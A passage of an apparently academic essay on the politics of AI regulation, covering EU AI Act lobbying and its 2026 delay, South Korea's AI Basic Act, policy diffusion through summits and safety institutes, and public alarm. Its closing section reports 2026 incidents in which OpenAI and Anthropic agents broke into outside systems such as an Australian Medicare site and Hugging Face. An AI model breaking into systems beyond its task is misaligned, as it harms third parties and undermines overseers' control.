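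Two European developers had an obvious interest in this outcome. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had received money from SAP and Bosch, and Fortune described the German government as an enthusiastic supporter of the company. Mistral, in France, had assigned its lobbying to Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, also attributed the outcome to pressure from the two companies, and dismissed the proposed codes as lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check.

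The order of events in France supports the critics. In December 2022 the French government backed a Council position that included plans for duties on general-purpose AI. Mistral's founders started the company the following spring, and by November 2023 France opposed such duties. The president was the same, and domestic politics had changed much less than the country's economic interests.

Lobbying is not the only possible explanation. ChatGPT had made the American lead obvious in those same months, which could have alarmed a government without any lobbying from Cédric O. Italy signed the paper too, although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The three governments also wanted the same commitments for large and small providers, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, so they were not simply trying to shift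 the costs onto foreign companies. An earlier idea would have bound only the largest providers, most of them American, but the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European firms less.

France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties in two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, and all but some open-source developers must also document the model for regulators and customers. Developers of models above the 10²⁵ computing threshold must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can still use codes to show that they comply, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or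 €15 million, whichever is higher. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

This outcome is consistent with an economic explanation, but not one based on lobbying alone. Two national champions and three large governments could not keep foundation models out of the law, though they may well have helped to make the lower tier's obligations light. The Commission said at the time that the upper tier covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the law's heaviest duties for foundation models fell on American companies. This is roughly what one would expect from a large importer of AI that also hopes to have its own developers.

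### The 2026 delay to the AI Act

The EU began to soften the Act before much of it applied. The duties on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or lending, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to give final approval to amendments postponing these duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

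The European Parliament said that postponing the high-risk duties would prevent legal uncertainty and that the changes would help companies comply. It also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery. Legislators postponed the duties when domestic firms would soon have had to pay to comply. This fits the economic explanation well, because the duties fall on banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe rather than mainly on a few American laboratories.

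The same amendments added the ban on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, so the EU was not simply deregulating. But that ban costs established European companies very little. Legislators may have been willing to tighten the rules because doing so didn't hurt their own industry, or they may have been responding to public anger.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has its own AI developers, including LG and Naver, and chose to promote and regulate them in a single law. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, provides state support for research, training data, data centres and start-ups. It also imposes transparency and safety duties, with extra responsibilities for "high-impact" AI that can endanger life, physical safety or basic rights, and gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis.

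South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Asia Business Daily, *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*). The act merged 19 bills. Members of the ruling party had filed five of them, opposition members twelve, and the two sides together the remaining two, according to the law firm Shin & Kim in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The vote took place 23 days after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after the Assembly impeached him. The parties were deeply divided on other matters, so which party governed does little to explain why the act passed.

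The South Korean government's reasons for the act were largely economic. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) said that leading countries were preparing AI rules that favoured themselves. Its minister, Yoo Sang-im, argued that the act would end uncertainty for companies, encourage large private and public investment and help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers. Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reported that an opposition sponsor gave a similar reason, complaining that the government had no legal basis to support or regulate the AI industry.

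Companies mostly wanted a law, as long as it was mild. At a parliamentary hearing in September 2024, Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research and later science minister, suggested a minimal set of standards, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). The head of FortyTwoMaru, an AI start-up, called for quick passage. In Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, another industry source said there was little disagreement because the act contained only basic provisions, but that the industry would object if stricter regulation followed.

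Industry also influenced the act's contents. Legislators dropped a list of prohibited AI practices because companies feared excessive regulation, as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. According to the same newspaper's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, a culture ministry official asked the committee for a duty to disclose generative AI's training data. An opposition member called this unacceptable, and the science minister said the government had already settled the matter. The article also reports that a ruling-party member objected to the science ministry's new power to investigate companies. The act kept that power despite the objection.

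The sharpest criticism came from civil society. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital-rights group Jinbonet, wrote for APC, an international network of such groups, that both parties had argued for AI companies and no legislator had fought for citizens' rights. His side also wanted a law quickly, but one that banned some practices, set stronger penalties and gave remedies to people harmed by AI. He saw the act as part of a global "race to the bottom", though that phrase usually describes governments that cut rules to attract business and doesn't quite fit a country that had just added some, even weak ones.

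Part of the industry also disliked the act. Five days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper in which it called the act a promotion law that blocks industry. It objected that definitions were vague and that a complaint alone could easily trigger an investigation, and it warned that the United States and Japan left companies freer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. In April 2025 the association's chairman asked for the act to be postponed by three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*.

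The government did not postpone the act, but it kept the cost to Korean firms low. Officials promised at least a year of guidance before penalties and said in January 2026 that only fully self-driving vehicles currently counted as high-impact AI. The special safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and officials said that virtually no model had reached that level. The duty to label AI-generated content applies more widely, covering Google and OpenAI as well as Korean companies. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported all this, along with the ministry's estimate that the act covers about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies.

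The promised certainty has been slow to arrive. By September 2026 the act's official help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duty (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In November the vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee was still promising legislation that companies could predict (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*). Legislators have proposed both loosening and tightening the rules. Of the amendment bills that 안 described in August, one would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling, and another would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do.

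South Korea offers the strongest evidence that demand for certainty can lead to binding rules. Officials, legislators and several companies had given certainty as a reason for the act by the time it passed, before they could know how it would turn out. The case is weaker evidence of how much regulation an AI industry will accept, because the companies that supported the act expected it to require little of them.

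### Whether the explanation can predict anything

The four mechanisms pull in different directions, so together they can explain almost any decision after the fact. If a country with an AI industry passes a law, this can be attributed to companies wanting legal certainty, and if it doesn't, to their lobbying or the government's fear of a race. Legal certainty was even a reason both to pass South Korea's act in 2024 and to postpone parts of the EU's in 2026.

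South Korea's AI law includes enforceable duties and Japan's mostly does not, a difference that the listed mechanisms do not predict. Both countries have domestic AI companies, and both governments feared that their countries would fall behind. They passed their laws within about five months of each other and presented them as help for industry. In its summary of the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, Japan's Cabinet Office gave the aim of becoming the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

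The economic explanation can predict more if researchers estimate, before a vote, how much of a rule's cost domestic firms would bear and how much foreign sellers would lose by leaving the market. A jurisdiction with a large market and few leading developers should then regulate early, and one whose own developers would pay most of the cost should hold back. The EU and the United States fit these predictions, but the predictions were drawn from those two cases.

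Brazil is a fairer test of the economic explanation. It has more than 200 million people and no leading frontier developer, so if the explanation is right, it should regulate AI more like the EU than like the United States. If the lower house rejects the country's pending AI bill, a defender of the explanation could say that Brazil feared losing investment in data centres. That might be true, but the defender could keep the explanation only by changing its mechanism after seeing the result.

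China is evidence against the simplest economic explanation, that states with leading AI developers avoid binding rules for fear of falling behind their rivals. It has leading developers and is competing with the United States, yet it imposed binding rules on domestic companies in 2022 and 2023. A defender of the explanation can point out that regulators softened the generative AI rules between the first draft and the final text, and that Chinese developers face little foreign competition at home. Both points help explain why the government could tolerate the economic burden of the rules, but its wish to control information explains much better why it wanted them.

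The economic explanation would clearly fail if a country imposed costly, enforceable duties mainly on its own leading developers, over their opposition, while their foreign competitors faced nothing similar. The legislature would also have to keep the duties once companies began paying to comply, because much can change between a law's passage and its first deadline, as it did in the EU. The American bill to require government review of frontier models before release would come close to such a case if Congress passed it over the developers' objections. It would be much weaker evidence if the developers supported it, because they might want certainty about the rules or a burden that smaller rivals could not bear.

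## The case for foreign influence: summits, imitation and pressure

Between November 2023 and May 2024, eight jurisdictions created or announced an AI safety institute or a similar body: Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and France. Few of them had a leading AI developer, and almost everywhere the same parties were in power as a year earlier. But their ministers had met at two summits in those seven months, and each government could see what the others were doing.

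According to the foreign-influence explanation, a state acts because other states have acted, because its minister needs something to announce at a summit, or because a stronger state presses it. This can explain action in countries where few voters or companies had asked for it. It can also explain why governments with very different traditions chose the same unusual design, a technical body that tests models but has no legal powers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes may be the first model of AI governance that several governments have adopted in a similar form.

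### Four ways a policy can spread

*Policy diffusion* occurs when one government's decision to adopt a policy influences another's. Researchers commonly distinguish four mechanisms: learning, imitation, competition and coercion. Each should produce different evidence.

A government learns from other countries when it looks at how a policy worked there before deciding whether to adopt it. We would then expect its officials to have written about the foreign results, and its own version to leave out whatever failed. Imitation means copying a policy because a respected country has it, or because the government would look backward without one. An imitating government may copy a policy before anyone knows whether the original works, and may keep wording that fits its own country badly.

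A government that competes tries not to lose business or influence to a rival, so its ministers and companies will probably keep mentioning that rival. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote to Congress in October 2024 that other nations were setting up institutes, so the United States needed to strengthen its own to keep its lead.

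If a government was coerced, there should be evidence of a threat or an offer, followed by a change that it had previously resisted. The change should also weaken once the pressure ends. A milder form of coercion exists inside the EU, where France must apply the AI Act whether or not its current government likes it, although France helped to write the law and voted for it.

Knowing when and where states adopted a policy is not enough to identify which of these mechanisms led them to do so. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines the public lists in which governments disclose the AI systems they use. It treats clusters in time and place as hints of diffusion but not as a test of any one mechanism. It also points out that consultants, professional networks and international organisations carry policies between countries,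 so two governments can adopt the same policy without direct contact.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known form of diffusion for laws is the *Brussels effect*, the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through its market or through imitation of its laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

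They distinguish a de facto effect from a de jure one. In the de facto version, a company that has rebuilt its medical software to satisfy the EU sells the same software everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost more. No other country changes its law. In the de jure version, another state adopts rules like the EU's.

Only the de jure version counts as adoption here, although the de facto version may lead to it. A company that already meets EU standards at home may lobby for a similar law so that its local competitors bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clearly reported case of this, an EU standard for environmental management that became the model for an international one in 1996.

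Siegmann and Anderljung expected another route to matter more. A government that already wants AI rules can use the EU's text as a blueprint, because the EU moved early and promotes its approach abroad. EU ideas can also enter international standards. The EU can also reward countries that follow it, as it did when it eased data transfers with Japan in return for stronger privacy rules. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect the AI Act to offer a comparable reward.

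As the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden use the terms, a state learns when it copies a rule that has proved successful, and imitates when it copies one before there are results. By these definitions, any government that has already copied the EU's main duties on high-risk AI has imitated rather than learned, because those duties do not apply until December 2027.

Their 2022 predictions have had mixed success. They thought the United States was unlikely to copy the EU, and at the federal level it hasn't. They also thought copying was especially likely in countries with significant EU trade. Yet the EU is by far the largest trading partner of both Britain and Switzerland, and neither has a law like the AI Act, while Vietnam has one even though it exports more to the United States than to the EU.

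Siegmann and Anderljung also warn that a law resembling the EU's does not prove EU influence. Two governments with the same problem may choose the same solution independently, especially when a new technology worries many countries at once. For example, California passed a rule in 2018, well before the Commission proposed the AI Act, that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. A country that adopts such a rule today may be following California, the EU or nobody. Siegmann and Anderljung recommend checking who acted first and then tracing how the influence could have spread. They add that a law can influence other governments before it passes, which makes the order of events harder to interpret.

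### Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law

Brazil and Vietnam are useful tests of the Brussels effect because neither has any prospect of joining the EU. Observers have traced both countries' texts to the AI Act.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate bill | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of risk | Banned uses, high risk, uses with transparency duties, the rest | "Excessive" risk (banned), high risk, the rest | High, medium and low, plus a list of banned acts |
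| General-purpose AI | Duties on model developers | Compulsory preliminary risk assessment | No duties on models as such |
| Examples of bans | Reading emotions at work, exploiting vulnerable people | Autonomous weapons, predicting crime from personality traits | Exploiting vulnerable groups, deceptive simulations of real people |
| Protected works in training data | Developers publish a summary | Developers publish a summary and pay rights holders | Existing intellectual property law |
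| Start | In stages from February 2025 | Not yet law; most duties would start 730 days after publication | March 2026, with more time for existing systems |

Brazil's first attempt at an AI law passed the lower house in September 2021 by 413 votes to 15. Its nine articles set out only general principles. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor in São Paulo, complained that the principles were ethical ones, based on EU regulation, and bound nobody, according to O Povo's *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta tecnologia de Inteligência Artificial* (2021).

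The deputy in charge of the bill, Luísa Canziani, said that the original text drew on the OECD's recommendation on AI, as Veja's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova marco legal para a inteligência artificial* reported. Siegmann and Anderljung write that the lower house's rapporteur named the EU as the main inspiration for changes to it. These accounts are compatible, because the OECD's principles already included many ideas from an EU expert group. EU language in the Brazilian bill could therefore have come directly from the EU or through the OECD, and the wording alone would not show which.

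The Senate then started again with a commission of jurists, whose draft became the present bill in 2023. A Senate committee held 14 public hearings, according to Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara*. Senators proposed 198 amendments, and the rapporteur accepted 84 of them at least in part. Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024) describes the committee's text as the rapporteur's seventh version. The hardest disputes were over domestic issues. Opposition senators kept social media algorithms off the high-risk list, while government senators preserved the protection for artists and writers.

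Two senators said that foreign laws had inspired the discussions but that the Senate had gone further on Brazilian concerns. The bill's provisions support this account. The EU also bans some attempts to predict crime from personality traits, but its AI Act does not cover military systems, so the bill's ban on autonomous weapons must have another origin. Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* notes that the bill also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Senate passed the bill about eighteen months before EU legislators approved their own ban on such systems. The bill would also require developers to pay for protected works, which the AI Act does not.

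In May 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of Brazil's lower house, said that its rapporteur had travelled abroad to study foreign regulation and would probably report on 9 June, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. Such trips are what we would expect to see if legislators were learning from other countries. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) found that on 5 November the lower house still had no report and no date for a vote. Any change by the lower house would also send the bill back to the Senate. Brazilian legislators have had foreign models to draw on since at least 2021, but the country still has no AI law, so the availability of models is not sufficient for adoption.

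Vietnam's text contains stronger signs of copying. Article 3, in the English version in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026), defines a provider as someone who puts an AI system on the market or into use under their own name, brand or trademark, even if a third party developed it. It also excludes personal, non-commercial use from the definition of a deployer. The EU's AI Act defines both terms in very similar words. Drafters who had never seen the EU's text might well have separated sellers from users, but they would have been less likely to choose the same labels, mention trademarks and make the same exception.

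Vietnam may also have drawn on sources other than the EU. Its definition of an AI system closely resembles the EU's, but the EU's follows the OECD's. *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law* (Dang and Thai, 2026), by two lawyers in Vietnam, attributes the wording to "global concepts". The law's separate definition of artificial intelligence seems to follow South Korea's AI Basic Act. It covers learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and language understanding by electronic means, and the Korean act lists the same five abilities in the same order.

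Vietnamese officials openly compared their AI law with foreign ones. In December 2025, one told a press conference that the law "ensures a higher safety level than South Korea's basic framework" and promotes development like Japan's, Le (2026) reports in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. Le adds that the government drafted the law in three months. That left very little time to study how foreign rules had worked, and most of those rules had not yet taken effect. Imitation, or a quick selection from several models, fits the evidence better than learning.

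Some of the selection was deliberate. The science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, said that the law does not regulate AI models because they are companies' internal creations and constantly change. In VietnamPlus' *Đặt con người ở vị trí trung tâm trong quản trị*, he calls leaving models unregulated international practice, although the EU does regulate general-purpose models. Vietnam's bans are also broader than the EU's. They cover forged material that threatens national security or public order, which gives the authorities wide powers over political content.

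None of this proves that Vietnam legislated because of the EU. Vietnam had already passed AI provisions in another 2025 law, and the new law repealed most of them, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law*. Le connects the new law to Communist Party leader To Lam's plan to make Vietnam a high-income country by 2045, and to a series of technology and security laws since 2024. A government can legislate for its own reasons and borrow the text to save time. Foreign influence explains much of the law's content, but it explains less well why Vietnam has a law when Brazil does not.

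Foreign examples can also help opponents of a law. An American industry association that represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta asked Vietnam for more time, arguing that rushed implementation in the EU and South Korea had created uncertainty.

### American pressure against foreign rules

Stronger states can press others to regulate less, and the United States has done so openly since 2025. In February of that year, Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In April, the American mission to the EU objected to the Commission's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

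The policy continued in 2026. At the Delhi summit in February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. One of the American institute's official tasks is still to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so it serves partly to discourage binding rules in other countries.

There is much less evidence that this pressure changed a law. The Commission published its code in July 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply the next month. In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties but left the model duties in place, even though the heaviest of these fall mostly on American developers. If Washington's objections had been the main cause of the delay, one would expect the EU to have postponed the model duties instead. European companies had their own reasons to ask for more time.

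Foreign influence is harder to judge in South Korea's case. In November 2025 it promised the United States not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules. The grace period before penalties under its AI Basic Act helps American companies, but Korean companies had also asked for relief.

Pressure may work best before a plan becomes a bill. British ministers reportedly delayed their AI bill in early 2025 partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A stronger ally doesn't need to make a threat in such a case, since a government can avoid a dispute by guessing what the ally wants. In September 2026, Báo Mới's *AI đi trước, chính sách chạy sau*, a Vietnamese article based on American media reports, described many states as waiting for the United States and China to set a direction. Foreign influence can therefore explain inaction as well as action, which makes the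 explanation harder to refute unless researchers specify in advance which foreign state should matter and what it wants.

### The summits and the spread of institutes

Governments have held four large international AI summits since 2023. The table compares the date each host's role became public with the history of its institute.

| Summit | Host role public | Host's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | June 2023 | Taskforce, April 2023; institute announced October, opened November 2023 |
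| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | By 2 November 2023 | Announced at the summit; created November 2024 |
| Paris, France, February 2025 | By 2 November 2023 | Evaluation programme, May 2024; national institute, January 2025 |
| Delhi, India, February 2026 | February 2025 | Consultations announced by October 2024; institute announced January 2025 |

Ten of the fifteen jurisdictions compared at the start have an institute, including all four summit hosts. Four jurisdictions drawn at random from the fifteen would all have one about 15 per cent of the time (210 of 1,365 possible draws). Hosts also aren't selected at random, because a government that already cares about AI safety is more likely both to offer a venue and to found an institute. Hosting is not a necessary condition, since the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Australia and the EU all have institutes without having been the main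 host of a summit.

Summits seem to explain timing better. Araujo and colleagues observe that the first two were key occasions for news about institutes. The clearest example is the American institute, which the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at Sunak's summit after he had promised the "world's first" AI safety institute. A British official said that Washington had told London of its plans months earlier and had timed the announcement for the event, according to Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). If the official was right, the US had decided to create its institute before the summit, which determined only when the plan became public. British influence could still have played a part, since the British taskforce dated from April and the two governments were in close contact.

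Attending a summit explains less than hosting one. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley declaration, including every country in the table of fifteen jurisdictions except Vietnam. Nine of those signatories have an institute, but Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland also signed and have none.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, call the spread of the idea after that the "Bletchley effect". They list institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU by mid-2024. These institutes differ considerably. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, while the EU's AI Office can enforce a law. This looks more like several governments adapting a common label to what they already had than exact copying.

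The Seoul summit gave governments another reason to have an institute. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and Raimondo launched an international network of institutes. Members could share tests and research, and a state without a technical body would have little to contribute. According to CSIS, the United States also had a strategic reason to take part. The EU's AI Office was about to develop codes of practice for the most powerful models, nearly all of them from American companies, and the network brought the United States into the same forum as that office.

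By September 2024 the network had nine countries and the EU as its initial members. Kenya was included, but Germany and Italy, which had signed the statement in Seoul, were not. CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes would follow. France created a national institute in 2025, and Australia included one in its plan that December. Kenya still has none. Membership may have encouraged France and Australia, but they may also have joined because they already intended to create institutes.

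In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had removed the word from its institute's name in February, and the United States had done the same in June. This sequence also looks like the diffusion of a label. It is also consistent with American pressure, since the Trump administration disliked the term, although Britain made the change first.

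### Testing the claim on South Korea and India

*Process tracing* means testing a causal claim within one case by looking for the evidence each rival explanation would leave. In a *hoop test*, researchers look for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the claim, but passing proves little because rival claims may pass too. In a *smoking-gun test*, they look for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, while not finding it weakens the claim only slightly.

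In a burglary case, whether the suspect was in town that night is a hoop test. A suspect who was abroad fails it and is ruled out, but passing is only weak evidence of guilt because thousands of other people were in town too. Finding the stolen watch in the suspect's drawer is a smoking gun, but not finding it there does not prove innocence, since the thief could have sold it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each result should change a researcher's mind. Suppose a claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and would pass a hoop test 95 per cent of the time if true and 60 per cent of the time if false. Passing raises its probability only to about 61 per cent (0.475 ÷ 0.775), but failing lowers it to about 11 per cent. Now suppose, from the same 50 per cent start, that a smoking gun would turn up 30 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 2 per cent if it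 were false. Finding it raises the probability to about 94 per cent, but not finding it lowers the probability only to about 42 per cent.

If South Korea founded its institute because it hosted a summit, the plan for the institute cannot predate the host role. The public record is consistent with this explanation. South Korea's role as host was public by 2 November 2023, and the government announced the institute at the summit the following May. A ministry proposal for the institute from the summer of 2023 would contradict the explanation.

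The test is weak because almost any explanation of the Korean institute would pass it. Britain, the United States and Japan all set up institutes between the announcement of South Korea's role and the Seoul summit, or just before. Canada and Singapore then set up similar institutes without hosting, and South Korea might have done so too. A memo in which officials asked for money for an institute so that the president had something to announce in May would be nearly conclusive evidence that hosting mattered. The fact that the institute was announced at the summit is weaker evidence, since governments tend to save good news for large audiences.

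The same claim fails for India. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that India had announced public consultations on an institute by October 2024. India announced the institute in January 2025, but its role as the next summit host became public only in February 2025. The claim could survive if the Indian government had privately known for months that it would host, but defenders of the claim would need a document that shows this.

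A broader claim fits India better. Safety was already a pillar of the government's AI mission when Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for an Indian institute in June 2024. They wrote that India had endorsed the idea at Bletchley and Seoul, and that an institute of its own would secure it a place in future discussions, including the coming summit in France. They also thought it might help India counteract burdensome regulation. The government's consultations followed within four months. India announced the institute less than two weeks before the opening of the Paris summit, which it co-chaired.

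So the summits may well have influenced India before it hosted one. The evidence would be stronger if it came from ministers or officials, since Mohanty and Bharadwaj were writing for a think tank and the government may have had other reasons. Still, the Indian case suggests that researchers should look at participation in the whole series of meetings, not only at who hosted.

### Galton's problem

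In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. If several had inherited or copied a custom from the same source, Tylor had counted one event more than once. *Galton's problem* is that cases which influence each other are not independent evidence.

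The loss of information can be large. For equally correlated cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.2, fifteen jurisdictions are equivalent to about four independent cases (15 ÷ 3.8). Nobody has measured the correlation for AI policy, and jurisdictions are unevenly connected, with France and the EU much closer than Kenya and Vietnam. But diffusion on the scale its advocates describe would leave far fewer than fifteen independent cases for testing any explanation, including the domestic and economic ones.

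The reverse mistake is to see copying where there is only a common cause. Max Weber's example was people on a street all opening their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could be a common cause for AI policy, since it alarmed many governments at once. Even if their ministers had never met, some of these governments would probably have created institutes within two years, and the dates would look much as they do now.

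If governments were responding to a common alarm, the response should have been strongest where people used or feared the new systems most, whatever the governments' foreign contacts. Diffusion should instead reach states that share advisers, attend the same meetings or belong to the same trade agreements, even where public interest was low. A common alarm explains why governments acted, but not why they gave their new bodies similar names and functions. Those similarities are therefore better evidence of diffusion than the similar timing, although they cannot show that a government without a foreign example to copy would have done nothing.

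To separate foreign influence from domestic causes, researchers would need dated drafts of the laws and of the institutes' founding documents, which would show when foreign wording entered. Budget requests would show whether a ministry wanted a testing body before its first summit invitation. Officials' travel reports and the foreign comparisons in their briefings could distinguish learning from imitation, and notes of trade talks might reveal pressure. The same records from countries that did nothing would be just as valuable, because if officials in Brazil or Kenya read the same British documents and attended the same meetings, exposure to the idea cannot have been enough to make a state act.

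Researchers could collect this evidence in Switzerland as events happen. The country has no AI safety institute and has offered to host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. If the government announces an institute shortly before that summit, its files should show whether anyone in Bern had asked for one before the offer to host.

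## The case for incidents and public alarm

Governments often leave a technology alone until it does visible harm or people fear that it will. According to the incident explanation, a shocking event makes doing nothing a bigger political risk than acting. Before the event, a minister who proposes a costly AI rule faces opposition from companies and little interest from voters. Afterwards, voters ask why nobody prevented the harm. If an event alarms several countries at once, governments with different parties, industries and allies should all act within a short time.

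Alarm doesn't always require a disaster. No AI catastrophe preceded the first institutes in 2023, but millions of people had tried ChatGPT by then, and some leading developers were themselves warning of extreme risks. That kind of alarm is hard to study because it didn't begin on a specific date. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, are a better test because researchers can compare what governments had planned before the news with what they did afterward.

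### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The harm can be small if the event shows that something worse could happen. Because everyone hears the news at about the same time, companies and ministries have little time to settle on a response in private.

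An American drug disaster shows how an incident can lead to a law. In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because its manufacturer had made it with a poisonous solvent. The following June, Congress passed a law that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But reformers had been trying to get a drug bill through Congress since 1933, and the deaths gave legislators a reason to finish it.

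John Kingdon, another political scientist, called such moments *policy windows*. In his account, a window opens when people recognise a problem, someone has a proposal ready and politicians have a reason to adopt it. A shocking event usually only makes people recognise the problem, though it sometimes also gives politicians a reason to act.

A veto point can also stop a proposal from becoming law, even when the public is paying close attention. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 US senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, but the measure needed 60 votes and failed.

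Public attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to surge and then decline as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, longer than most scandals stay in the news. An incident should therefore lead most easily to measures a government can take quickly and alone, such as more money for an institute, and to a law mainly where a bill already exists.

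### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was training or testing the agents behind the best-known incidents when they occurred. On 18 June, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI then reviewed its past training and testing and found the Australian breach.

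By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It had confirmed that its agents obtained data from at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems, though the company said it had found no case involving the Australian government.

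The known damage in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records or personal information. According to documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September described the breach as "low impact" and without regulatory implications, though the point about regulation may have referred only to the agency's own legal duties. Yet less than eight weeks after the briefing, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator, while conceding that the direct consequences of the breach had been minor.

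OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach seems to have angered politicians more than the damage did. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. Albanese revealed the breach to the public in late September.

The Medicare breach does not quite fit Birkland's definition because officials knew about it before the public did, and they used the time to prepare. One official told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The harm also lay mostly in what the incident suggested about future agents.

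Some officials were worried before any of this became public. On 22 June, four days after a breach that no government yet knew about, the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between when a security flaw is discovered and when attackers use it. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, told leaders to "act now". It advised organisations on their own defences and did not propose rules for AI developers.

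### What Britain, the United States and the EU did next

The table compares the main measures in three countries with what existed before 16 July, when Hugging Face made its break-in public.

| Country | Measure in autumn 2026 | Legal force by early December | Already in place or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary White House accord, 29 September | None | Order for a voluntary testing framework, 2 June |
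| Britain | Possible AI incident reporting, 12 October | None yet | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
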